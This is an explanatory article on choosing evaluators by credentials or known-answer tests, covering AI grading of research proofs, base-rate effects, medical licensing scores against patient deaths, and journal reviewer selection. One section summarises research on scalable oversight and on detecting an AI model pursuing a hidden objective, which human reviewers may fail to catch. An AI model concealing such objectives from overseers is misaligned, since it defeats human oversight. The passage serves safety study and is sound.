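# Credentials and known-answer tests as ways to choose reviewers, annotators and AI judges

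## Two ways to decide whose judgement to trust

Credentials and known-answer tests are two ways to choose a judge for expert work that the chooser cannot check. A journal editor needs such a judge whenever a manuscript is outside the editor's field. A company that trains an AI model to write mathematical proofs also needs one, because it must know which proofs are right before rewarding the model for them or announcing them.

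OpenAI ran into this difficulty in February 2026. A group of academic mathematicians had started First Proof, a project to test how well AI systems do research mathematics, and had set ten problems whose solutions they held but had not published. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten and posted the attempts on 14 February, believing that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it reversed that view, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by the wider community. OpenAI still thought five other attempts had a high chance of being correct. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the post says that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of the staff, but nobody in the post says this about problem 2. OpenAI also acknowledges there that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

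An evaluator is a person or AI system that judges the quality or correctness of someone else's work. Evaluators include referees, exam markers, annotators (people who label or rate data for training AI models) and AI judges (models that score or pass the output of a person or another model). A credential is a status that an institution grants and that others take as evidence of good judgement, such as a licence, a board certification, an academic rank or an appointment as referee. It records past training and an institution's decision. In a known-answer test, the evaluator judges cases whose correct verdicts the tester already has, and the result is a list of the evaluator's verdicts on those cases.

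Academic mathematics relies largely on credentials, and so did First Proof when it began formally grading AI-written proofs. For the second round, in June 2026, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers asked each problem's author to suggest mathematicians with the expertise to grade it. Thirty accepted, three for each problem. Two or three of them graded each proof, which carried an animal's name in place of the AI system's. The organisers already had a human proof of each problem, refereed by a separate expert. But they chose the graders because a colleague who knew the field had recommended them, not because of their marks on a set of trial proofs. Journal editors choose reviewers in much the same way. According to guidance from PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals, editors turn first to researchers they know and then to researchers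 whose work they know. *How to Select Reviewers*, from EASE, an association of science editors, adds the paper's reference list, conference speakers and the authors' own recommendations.

The two methods overlap. A licensing examination is a known-answer test, since examiners score it against an answer key, though the licence also depends on other requirements and a formal decision. A known-answer test can in turn rely on credentials. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a 2026 paper on getting AI models to check proofs, takes its answer key from the reports of First Proof's referees, who were chosen for their credentials. It starts with the 39 proofs from the June round, drops one system's error-ridden output, and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed. This leaves 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

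The value of either method depends partly on how closely the test resembles the work. A gold item, meaning a single case with a known answer used to screen or monitor an evaluator, can sit unmarked in an annotator's ordinary queue and look like any other case. A written question about a patient is much less like a consultation, and researchers have needed data to find out whether marks on such questions predict how patients fare. It also matters how recent the test is. A doctor may have sat the licensing examination thirty years ago, whereas an AI judge can be tested at any time and should be retested after every update, because a new version of the model is in effect a new evaluator. The credential's advantage is that an institution vouches for it and can withdraw it. A medical board can hear complaints and take a licence away, while usually only the person who ran a private test vouches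 for its scores.

### Counting an evaluator's errors

A tester who knows the answers can measure two kinds of success separately. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that an evaluator flags. Specificity is the share of sound items that the evaluator passes. Both require a decision about what counts as faulty. First Proof's referees had four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and the organisers drew the line between minor and major revisions. An error was minor if the referee felt confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix.

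An evaluator can have high accuracy and still be useless. On the 16-proof test set, someone who rejected every proof unread would be right on 13 of 16, or 81%. They would catch every flawed proof (100% sensitivity) but accept none of the correct ones (zero specificity). Because the set has only three correct proofs, it can measure specificity only in steps of a third.

Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty. It is a property of the pile of work, not of the evaluator, but it decides how far anyone should trust the evaluator's flags. Take an evaluator with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, reading 1,000 items:

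| Faulty items in the 1,000 | Faulty items flagged | Faulty items missed | Sound items flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 70 | 310 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 107 | 7% |

The evaluator is the same in every row, but as faults become rarer, it has fewer to catch and more sound items to flag wrongly at the same 10% rate. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is prevalence, the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). In the bottom row, this share is less than a tenth of the 80% sensitivity, though the two are easy to confuse. Passes become more reliable as faults become rarer, with 91% of passed items sound in the top row and 99.8% in the bottom one.

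AI-written mathematics has been moving down this table. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls an OpenAI model repeatedly and checks its work, solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in June 2026 and nine of ten in October, according to First Proof (2026). If each unsolved problem counts as one faulty proof, the prevalence of faulty proofs fell from 30% to 10%. Three in four of the table evaluator's flags would have been right in June and slightly fewer than half in October, even though the evaluator had become no worse at detecting faulty proofs.

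The gap between a test set and real use can be even wider. On the 16 refereed proofs, about 97% of this evaluator's flags would be right, because most of the proofs are bad. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen others that had needed repairs, which it called normal for mathematics at this level. If those 17 were the only faults, each in a different family, the evaluator would raise about 49 flags over the 372 families, and about 14 of them, or 28%, would be right. More faults may have surfaced since, which would raise the figure. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both collections, which may be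 false if the remaining faults are subtler than those in the test (an instance of spectrum bias).

### Where known answers come from

An answer can become known in four ways:

- A later outcome settles it, as when a biopsy confirms or overturns a radiologist's reading of a scan.
- The tester constructs the item to have a known quality, as in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), where one AI model writes a student's solution meant to earn a chosen mark and another grades it independently to see whether it would.
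- A machine settles it, by running a program or by checking a formal proof step by step.
- Experts agree on it, and the tester adopts their shared verdict as the answer, which makes it a consensus label.

Mechanical proof is the strongest of these sources, and mathematicians can increasingly get it through Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models on open problems, says it requires Lean proofs in its newer tests because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. These problems offer no concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a computer could check with little computation. In the newer tests, a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

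Even so, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind, though this can be quick. One manuscript in the October release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip, and Leech and colleagues note that the Lean version states this result in nine lines, using the standard library's definition of the function. They put the share of results in the release with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and readers have to check the rest.

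First Proof had 39 graded proofs, and 29 or 30 were left after one system's output was removed. The referees, specialists chosen by the people who had solved the problems, agreed on only 16 of these, though some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring grades. A test set made only from those 16 leaves out whatever divided the referees. A consensus label can also be wrong if the experts share a blind spot, and counting votes will not reveal the error.

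### Cases that nobody can check in time

A case is checkable if somebody can establish the correct verdict independently of the evaluator, now or later. It is uncheckable if no such verdict is available when it is needed. The same piece of work can therefore be uncheckable at first and checkable later. OpenAI's proof for problem 2 was uncheckable for the staff who had to decide what to say about it on 14 February. A week later it had a known answer, and anyone could have used it to test a referee.

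Many cases that arise in supervising AI systems can't be checked, some only because there is too much to review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human supervision comes under strain when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. First Proof's referees met for two days in June to grade 39 proofs of at most twelve pages each. At that pace, the 722 manuscripts from October would take 18 or 19 such meetings, and the one on the zeta function alone is 199 pages long. OpenAI's model spent an average of about three hours of computing on each result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how people could keep up with output on that scale, for instance when AI systems write the code and run the experiments for a research programme.

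More reviewers would help with volume, but they would help less where the system is better at the task than any of them. This problem is called scalable oversight. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs.

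Other cases are hard to check because no clear standard exists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, though they find it hard to specify what makes it one. Problems arise when a task is fuzzy and human judgement on it is also systematically flawed. The paper's main example comes from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Before a company deploys a new model, someone must estimate from a body of experiments how likely the model is to be pursuing a hidden objective. Seeing how the model behaves when it could do serious harm would settle the question, but nobody can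 safely run that test. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much it shows.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects poor judgement through repeated trial. Their example is the light-bearing aether, which physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. But they argue that this kind of correction requires mistakes that people can survive, and that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw. They present this as an argument rather than a measured result, and it applies most strongly to the final judgement about a powerful model. Much of the work behind that judgement is easier to check, such as writing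 the code for an experiment, which they count as a crisp task.

They also propose testing evaluators on cases close to the hard ones. A tester can use research whose results appeared after the AI model's training data ends, so that the answer exists but the model has not seen it. Or the tester can take questions that specialists find easy and laypeople find hard, and measure how well laypeople do with various kinds of help. Like all known-answer tests, both are limited to cases that someone can check. Credentials have the same limit, because the examiners and committees who grant them also had to rely on work that somebody could assess. The central question is therefore whether an evaluator's record on cases with known answers predicts the evaluator's reliability where no answer is available, and whether a credential adds any information that the record lacks.

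## Do licensing and board examination scores predict patient outcomes?

In medicine, researchers can link doctors' scores on standard examinations, whose questions have known answers, to hospital records of which patients each doctor treated and which of them died. To practise in the United States, a doctor needs a licence, which requires a medical degree and passing all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Board certification is a separate credential in a specialty, and some licensed doctors practise without it. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists, who specialise in the general medicine of adults. Almost all internists take its examination at the end of residency, the years of supervised training after medical school.

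Arguments for these examinations often mix three claims: that patients of certified doctors do better than patients of uncertified ones, that patients do better the higher their doctor scored, and that the pass mark is set correctly, so that the candidates who fail would have done enough harm to justify excluding them. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, scores might predict deaths very well on an examination that nobody fails, but its certificate would be useless for telling good doctors from bad ones.

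Much of the recent research measures the predictive validity of scores, meaning how well a test score forecasts later performance on the work that matters. Some older validity studies examined an easier prediction, from one exam to another. According to *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, several of them compared marks at medical school with marks on later licensing examinations and found that students who did well on the first tended to do well on the second.

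### Scores and deaths in hospital

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients. Their patients, whose median age was 79, were all on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, and had 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. The researchers compared doctors in the top quarter of certification scores with those in the bottom quarter, adjusting for the patients' characteristics, the doctor's years of experience and the calendar year. They also used hospital fixed effects, which give each hospital its own baseline, so the comparison is between doctors in the same hospital.

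*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) studied the licensing examination using Pennsylvania records of 150,907 patients with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. The patients were treated by 1,744 physicians in 170 hospitals, and about 2.7% died in hospital. Each physician's score was an average of standardised marks on the three parts of the examination. The researchers used a multilevel model to account for similarities among patients of the same physician and among physicians in the same hospital. Norcini and colleagues had analysed the same data in 2024 with a different method and found much the same effect. Because the two papers share their data, their agreement is a check on the method, and they do not count as two independent samples.

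Doctors can keep their ABIM certification through the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA), which consists of up to 30 open-book questions a quarter over five years. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays that compared first-year LKA scores with patient outcomes, again among doctors in the same hospital. The outcomes came from the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so the study can show that knowledge and good outcomes are associated, but not that scores predict later outcomes. What the doctors saw in those two years may also have affected their scores.

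Scores on the same assessment also predict how doctors order tests. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a study of 7,089 general internists and 898,365 Medicare patients. The study covered 25 low-value services, such as prostate cancer blood tests in men aged 75 or older.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) | Absolute difference per 1,000 |
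|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Top v. bottom quarter | Death within 7 days | −8.0% (−13.0 to −3.1) | about −3 |
| Gray and colleagues | Top v. bottom quarter | Death within 30 days | −3.5% (−6.7 to −0.4) | about −3 |
| Gray and colleagues | Top v. bottom quarter | Readmission within 7 days | −9.3% (−13.0 to −5.7) | about −5 |
| Abulela and colleagues | One standard deviation higher | Death in hospital | odds −6% (−11 to −1) | about −1.6 |
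| ABIM | Top v. bottom quarter | Death within 7 days | −8% | −4.1 |
| ABIM | Top v. bottom quarter | Readmission within 7 days | −5% | −3.1 |
| Almanac | Top v. bottom quarter | Any low-value service | −7.9% | −25 |

The absolute figures in the first four rows are approximate because they come from applying the relative difference to the average rate for all patients. In the Medicare study, 3.5% of patients died within seven days and 8.8% within thirty. Between day seven and day thirty, the relative gap in deaths between high and low scorers' patients shrinks, but the absolute gap stays at about three per 1,000, so it seems to arise in the first week. The study found no link between scores and length of stay or readmission within thirty days.

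A patient choosing between two doctors would gain very little from seeing their exam scores, but a difference of three deaths per 1,000 adds up across a health system. If the difference is causal, and bottom-quarter doctors handled a quarter of the 455,120 stays, care at the top quarter's standard would have prevented roughly 320 early deaths. *Journal Club*, a critique of Norcini and colleagues' analysis on the Sheriff of Sodium blog, describes the benefit to a patient as small. It puts the absolute difference in mortality at 0.2 percentage points for two-thirds of doctors, and the saving in hospital time at less than two hours per standard deviation of score.

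Before adding any predictors, Abulela and colleagues split the variation in Pennsylvania patients' chances of dying into differences between hospitals, between physicians, and among patients of the same physician. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 0.19 between physicians and 0.48 between hospitals. A logistic model fixes the remaining variance, among patients of the same physician, at π²/3, or about 3.29. Physicians therefore account for 5% of the total (0.19/3.96) and hospitals for 12%. Some of both shares must reflect sicker patients going to particular physicians and hospitals, because this model did not adjust for illness.

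In the final model, the remaining variance between doctors is 0.20, and one standard deviation of examination score shifts the log-odds of death by about 0.06. The score therefore contributes a variance of 0.06² = 0.0036, just under 2% of the variation between doctors. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.14 between a doctor's score and the doctor's effect on mortality. The score is informative, but most of the difference between doctors' death rates comes from other factors.

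### Examination marks and supervisors' ratings

US training programmes also give residents milestone ratings, which periodically assess competencies ranging from medical knowledge to professionalism. Although these ratings draw on months of observation, Gray and colleagues found that doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% more early deaths among their patients than doctors with low ones, with an interval from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more. That interval allows for a small benefit, but not one as large as the 8% difference between doctors with high and low examination scores. The separate rating for medical knowledge, which the examination also tests, was no better a predictor.

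In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Gray, who works for ABIM, took the result as support for standardised examinations over evaluators' subjective judgements. Evaluators' ratings do carry some information, though, since they correlated with ABIM examination scores in a study from 2013–14 that Abdel-Aziz, Barnett and colleagues cite in *Additional tools to boost internal medicine residents’ evaluations* (2019). *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that residents rated higher for professionalism and communication got better answers from their patients on every survey question about behaviour and communication in their first year of independent practice. The same paper cites a study of general surgeons in which the ratings had no association with complications.

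Canadian evidence suggests that reliance on human judgement does not fully explain the trouble with supervisors' ratings. From the early 1990s until 2021, candidates for a Canadian medical licence took a clinical skills examination. In its early form, physicians watched and graded candidates as they saw 20 simulated patients. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), followed 3,424 doctors who took the examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the provincial regulators had received 1,116 complaints about these doctors and had upheld 696 after investigation.

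Doctors with communication scores in the bottom quarter had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, country of training and province, their rate was 52% higher. These doctors received 34% of all upheld complaints. About a tenth of all upheld complaints led to recommendations for counselling, training or discipline, the rest ended in warnings, and none led to the immediate loss of a licence. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a British study that linked examination records to disciplinary records, found the same pattern for formal sanctions.

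Both the Canadian communication marks and the milestone ratings were observers' judgements. But in Canada, every candidate met simulated patients in situations the examiners had chosen in advance, such as a terminally ill patient refusing treatment. Supervisors rate residents on whatever cases come in, and a resident rated "high" at one hospital might be rated "medium" at another. This difference could explain why the Canadian marks predicted complaints while the milestone ratings did not predict deaths, although the two studies also measured different outcomes.

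How well an examination predicts complaints also depends on its questions. In the Canadian written paper, marks for clinical decision-making predicted complaints better than the multiple-choice marks did. A decision-making mark two standard deviations lower went with 51% more complaints, compared with 25% more for the same drop in the multiple-choice mark. The decision-making questions focus on the steps in a case where doctors tend to make errors that could harm the patient. Marks for taking a history and examining the patient, and for solving problems afterwards, had no relation to complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing the material for those parts to focus on error-prone steps too.

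They also think their result for communication is an underestimate, because random error in a score makes its relation to other measures look weaker. The communication score came from only three or four cases, and its reliability was about 0.41, where 1 means no measurement error. They estimated that a fair pass-or-fail decision on communication would need 10 to 14 cases. The Medical Council of Canada, which ran the examination, had already added enough cases to meet that standard by the time they published.

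### Range restriction

Studies of practising doctors have a gap in their data, because people who never pass the licensing examination never treat patients on their own. Researchers see only the upper part of the range of scores. This is range restriction, and it usually makes a test look less predictive than it is. In an invented example, eight candidates sit an examination and all of them, whatever their mark, go on to practise:

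| Examination score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 patients | 42 | 37 | 36 | 39 | 38 | 33 | 32 | 35 |

Across all eight candidates, the correlation between score and death rate is −0.75, and the score accounts for 57% of the variation in death rates. With a pass mark of 65, only the four candidates on the right would get a licence. Among those four, the correlation is −0.49, and the score accounts for 24% of the variation. A researcher with data only on licensed doctors would therefore conclude that the same examination predicts death rates much less well.

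In both groups, a score ten points higher is associated with one fewer death per 1,000 patients. But the licensed doctors' scores are about half as spread out, so the effect per standard deviation is about half as large. Abulela and colleagues standardised scores on their own sample of licensed doctors, and they argue that their 6% therefore probably understates the true association.

The argument is sound if the trend between scores and outcomes continues below the pass mark, but data on doctors who passed can't show whether it does. Canada provides some evidence because it phased in its new examination. Of the doctors whom Tamblyn and colleagues followed, 230 had failed the clinical skills examination at their first attempt, and 52 of these never passed it but got licences under transitional rules. The communication scores therefore ranged from 31 to 723, on a scale with a mean of 500 and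 a standard deviation of 100. Complaints rose steadily as communication scores fell. They also rose as decision-making scores fell from 600 to 450, but showed no systematic trend outside that range. Extending the slope downwards from the middle of the decision-making scale would therefore have predicted too many complaints at the bottom.

### Where the pass mark falls

Scores can be related to outcomes even if the pass mark is in the wrong place. In the Medicare study, even the bottom quarter of doctors had passed, according to Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024). The 8% gap is therefore among doctors the board had judged competent. Abulela and colleagues did not look for a score at which the association with deaths begins, and they leave that to future work.

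Tamblyn and colleagues looked for a threshold. They reasoned that a licensing examination is meant to secure a minimum level of skill, so complaints might be frequent below some score and uniformly low above it. If so, the pass mark should sit at that score. For communication, they found no significant departure from a straight line. If the relationship is linear, any pass mark excludes some doctors who are only slightly worse than the weakest it admits. The choice of pass mark then depends on how many doctors a country needs and who would treat the patients instead, neither of which can be determined from examination data. The 52 doctors who never passed are too few to help much, because at the average rate a group of that size would have drawn only about ten upheld complaints over the whole study.

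Board certification should be easier to study than licensing, because doctors who fail the exam can still practise. Researchers could compare doctors who narrowly passed with doctors who narrowly failed. The two groups would be nearly equal in knowledge, so any difference in their patients' outcomes would reflect the certificate and any jobs it helps them get. To learn whether the pass mark should be higher or lower, researchers would also need to know how outcomes change with score above and below it.

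### Certified and uncertified doctors

Direct comparisons of certified and uncertified doctors in the United States have given mixed results. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes three studies of heart patients. Chen and colleagues examined the charts of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks and found that certified doctors were more likely to give recommended drugs such as aspirin, but that their patients were no more likely to survive. Norcini and colleagues found lower mortality among patients of certified doctors. Kelly and Hellinger found lower mortality with certified doctors among heart-attack patients who had no surgery, but no difference among patients who had bypass operations or cardiac catheterisation.

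The Pennsylvania study does not settle the question either. Abulela and colleagues included certification as a predictor alongside the examination score and dropped it from the final model because it was not statistically significant. Its coefficient of −0.14 means about 13% lower odds of death with a certified doctor, roughly twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in score, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

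Most of the Japanese evidence is about surgery, where the differences are larger. Anazawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery*, analysed 78,972 operations to remove the head of the pancreas between 2014 and 2020. The surgical society for this field certifies both surgeons and hospitals, and 37% to 53% of candidates passed its examination in recent years. By 2020, the adjusted odds of death were about 22% lower with a certified surgeon than with an uncertified one, and 56% lower in the top class of certified hospital than in an uncertified hospital. About 2% of patients died overall, so the difference is roughly four deaths per 1,000 operations for surgeons and more than ten for hospitals.

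Hospitals in the top class must perform at least 50 advanced operations of this kind a year, so the comparison is partly between busy and quiet hospitals. But the researchers also adjusted for blood loss and the length of the operation, both of which a good surgeon can reduce, so they may have removed part of the certified surgeons' real advantage. The paper concludes that certification and a national database of operations reduced deaths. Its figures give little support for crediting certification, because the odds of death fell by about a third for patients of both certified and uncertified surgeons.

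Two other operations show a similar pattern. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports surgery-related mortality of 1.7% with certified oesophageal surgeons and 2.2% with others. In *Comparative study of the short-term outcomes of gastric cancer surgery*, mortality after partial removal of the stomach was 0.4% in the highest class of certified hospitals and 1.6% in uncertified ones, while complication rates did not differ significantly. After removal of the whole stomach, certified hospitals had slightly more complications, about 10% against 9%, but again fewer deaths. Their lower mortality may therefore come from how staff treat complications, which depends on many people besides the surgeon.

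A credential is also less informative when almost everyone has it. More than 6,000 Japanese surgeons have general certification in gastroenterological surgery, and 94.5% of operations to remove the oesophagus take place in hospitals with at least two of them. The pancreatic society has certified just over 600 surgeons. *Impact of a board certification system and implementation of clinical practice guidelines*, a study of the same pancreatic operation, found lower mortality in hospitals that had a surgeon with the rarer certificate. It found no marked correlation between mortality and having a surgeon with the more common one, although hospitals that the larger society had certified did have lower mortality.

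Outside surgery, *Impact of medical oncologist certification on survival outcomes in metastatic colorectal cancer* (Seguchi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) followed 358 patients with advanced bowel cancer. Median survival was 36.5 months for patients enrolled by a certified oncologist and 30.7 months for the rest. After adjustment, the certified oncologists' patients had a 27% lower risk of death at any given time (interval 3% to 45%). Certified and uncertified doctors followed treatment guidelines equally often, in 97% of cases across all cancers.

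The evidence linking this large six-month difference to the doctor is weak. The enrolling doctor was not always the one who treated the patient. The researchers took certification status from a register dated December 2025, but enrolment ended in early 2022, so a doctor who became certified in between would count as certified throughout. They adjusted for region but not for the individual hospital. In their sensitivity analysis, a fairly weak unmeasured factor could make the result statistically insignificant if it raised the chance of having a certified doctor and the chance of survival by about 14% each.

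### Objections to the evidence on scores

Examining boards study their own tests. Gray and several co-authors work for ABIM, and researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) carried out the Pennsylvania study. The Sheriff of Sodium, a blog, argues that the danger is unconscious bias in the many small choices an analysis requires. It cites a project in which 29 research teams received the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their estimates for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds. The NBME controls access to USMLE data, and outsiders can't try other reasonable models because they can't get the scores.

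The best reply to this objection is that different organisations have found similar results with different examinations and outcomes. The reply is only partial because the Medical Council of Canada also helped fund the work on complaints, and some of its staff co-wrote it. However, a university researcher had full access to the data, and a public research agency shared the cost. Independent access to the scores would remove the objection, but statistical adjustment cannot.

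A second difficulty is that hospitals and teams treat patients, and no doctor does so alone. An inpatient may see an emergency doctor, a radiologist, several nurses and whoever is on call at night. The Sheriff of Sodium considers this fatal to the whole exercise. Here the choice of statistical model makes a difference. In a simple version, the log-odds of death are

α + β × score + γ × patient characteristics,

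where α is the hospital's baseline and β is the effect of interest. With hospital fixed effects, as in the Medicare study, the researchers estimate a separate α for every hospital, and β comes only from differences between colleagues. Better equipment or nursing across a whole hospital can't produce the result. Abulela and colleagues instead treated the hospital baselines as random draws unrelated to the doctors' scores. If high scorers tend to work in good hospitals, that assumption is false and β takes credit for some of what the hospital does. Their 6% is more exposed to this objection than the 8% in the Medicare study.

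Differences within a hospital could still affect the association, since high scorers might work on better-staffed wards or receive patients who are healthier in ways the records don't show. Errors about who treated whom are less of a concern, because crediting deaths to the wrong doctor at random would blur a real association and would not create a false one. Teamwork may be part of how good doctors get good results, since top-quarter doctors in the Medicare study called in specialists 2.4% more often. There is also some evidence from outpatient care. In *Association between primary care physician diagnostic knowledge and death, hospitalisation*, Gray, Vandergrift and McCoy (2021) looked at visits for problems where a missed diagnosis is dangerous. Patients had fewer bad outcomes afterwards if their doctor had done well on the diagnostic questions in the board examination.

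High scorers also get better training and better posts. Residency programmes use USMLE scores to choose among applicants, so a small early difference in marks can lead to a large difference in teaching and opportunity. The Sheriff of Sodium suspects that the prestige of a doctor's medical school, or even marks in undergraduate chemistry, would predict deaths just as well. Fixed effects account for differences between current posts by comparing doctors at the same hospital, but they don't account for differences in earlier training. Bruce Landon, a Harvard co-author of the Medicare study, said that the examinations measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes", but this kind of comparison can't establish that the knowledge itself causes the improvement.

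Someone choosing a doctor can use a score that predicts outcomes without knowing why it does. A board that wants to save lives by making doctors study harder for the examination needs to know the reason, because extra study might raise their scores without giving them what the high scorers learned in residency. The reason also matters when an AI system passes the same examination, because the system has had no residency.

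## Choosing referees and annotators by status and experience

Referees and annotators take no licensing exam, so whoever picks them has to look for other signs of good judgement. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the leading journal in its specialty, editors consider how well a reviewer's expertise matches the paper, whether the reviewer is available, and how good the reviewer's past reviews were. New reviewers have no past reviews at the journal, so they must instead have published at least two peer-reviewed papers as first author. They either nominate themselves or are recommended by an editor (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*). In the interviews for *Journal editors’ perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, editors of biomedical journals agreed that reviewers should be experts who have published research, but disagreed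 substantially about what makes someone an expert.

People who build or test AI models recruit annotators in similar ways. For clinical judgements they look for members of a profession, such as psychiatrists. For everyday language tasks they often use a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They can filter workers there by how many tasks they have completed and what share the customers accepted. Amazon also awards a "Masters" badge to workers it considers consistently good. An "expert" annotator can have quite modest qualifications. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares how experts, students, crowdworkers and an AI model label opinions about things like food and service. Its expert annotator was a PhD student who had helped curate the original labels.

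### Rank, training and the quality of reviews

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied whether reviewers' backgrounds predict how good their reviews are. They surveyed the regular reviewers at *Annals* and got usable answers from 306, who had written 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts between 2002 and 2005. The journal's editors scored every review from 1 to 5. Most of the reviewers had strong credentials: 61% were associate or full professors, 62% had led a grant-funded project, and 57% had formal training in critical appraisal, the skill of judging research evidence.

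Callaham and Tercier compared acceptable reviews (3 or above) with unacceptable ones, and excellent reviews (4 or 5) with satisfactory ones. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and leading a grant predicted neither outcome. Working in a university-run hospital was associated with better reviews in both comparisons, experience of assessing grant applications only in the first, and editorial board membership only in the second. Reviewers who had served on research ethics boards did slightly worse.

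Even the effects Callaham and Tercier found were small. About 93% of all the reviews were acceptable, so the odds ratio of 1.85 for university hospitals means roughly 95% of reviews from those hospitals were acceptable, compared with 91% from elsewhere. They used the area under the curve to measure how well all the characteristics together predicted quality. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen better review above a randomly chosen worse one (0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect). It was 0.52 for the first comparison and 0.53 for the second. Based on the odds ratios, the hospital difference alone should give about 0.57, a little higher than either figure, but even 0.57 would be of little use to an editor.

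Earlier studies had also given little support to choosing reviewers by rank. According to Callaham and Tercier's summary, Stossel found that reviewers for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* with high rank and a reputation as leaders wrote the lowest proportion of good reviews and most often refused to review. In *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993) studied 201 reviewers for a journal of internal medicine. They found that 37% of full professors wrote good reviews, compared with 51% of assistant professors and fellows, though the difference could be due to chance.

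Evans and colleagues found that a reviewer who was under 40, from a top institution, well known to the editor and unaware of who had written the manuscript had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and whether reviewers know who wrote a manuscript depends partly on the journal's procedure. Some reviewers may also be well known to the editor partly because they have written good reviews in the past.

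Black's study of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ* found that reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variance in quality. Academic appointment, publication experience and editorial board membership made no difference.

### Training and mentoring reviewers

A journal that cannot identify good reviewers in advance might try to train them. Over four years, Houry and colleagues gave new reviewers at *Annals* the usual written guidance and randomly assigned some of them mentors from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. A mentor also reviewed each of the first three manuscripts that a newcomer reviewed, and the two could discuss it by phone or email.

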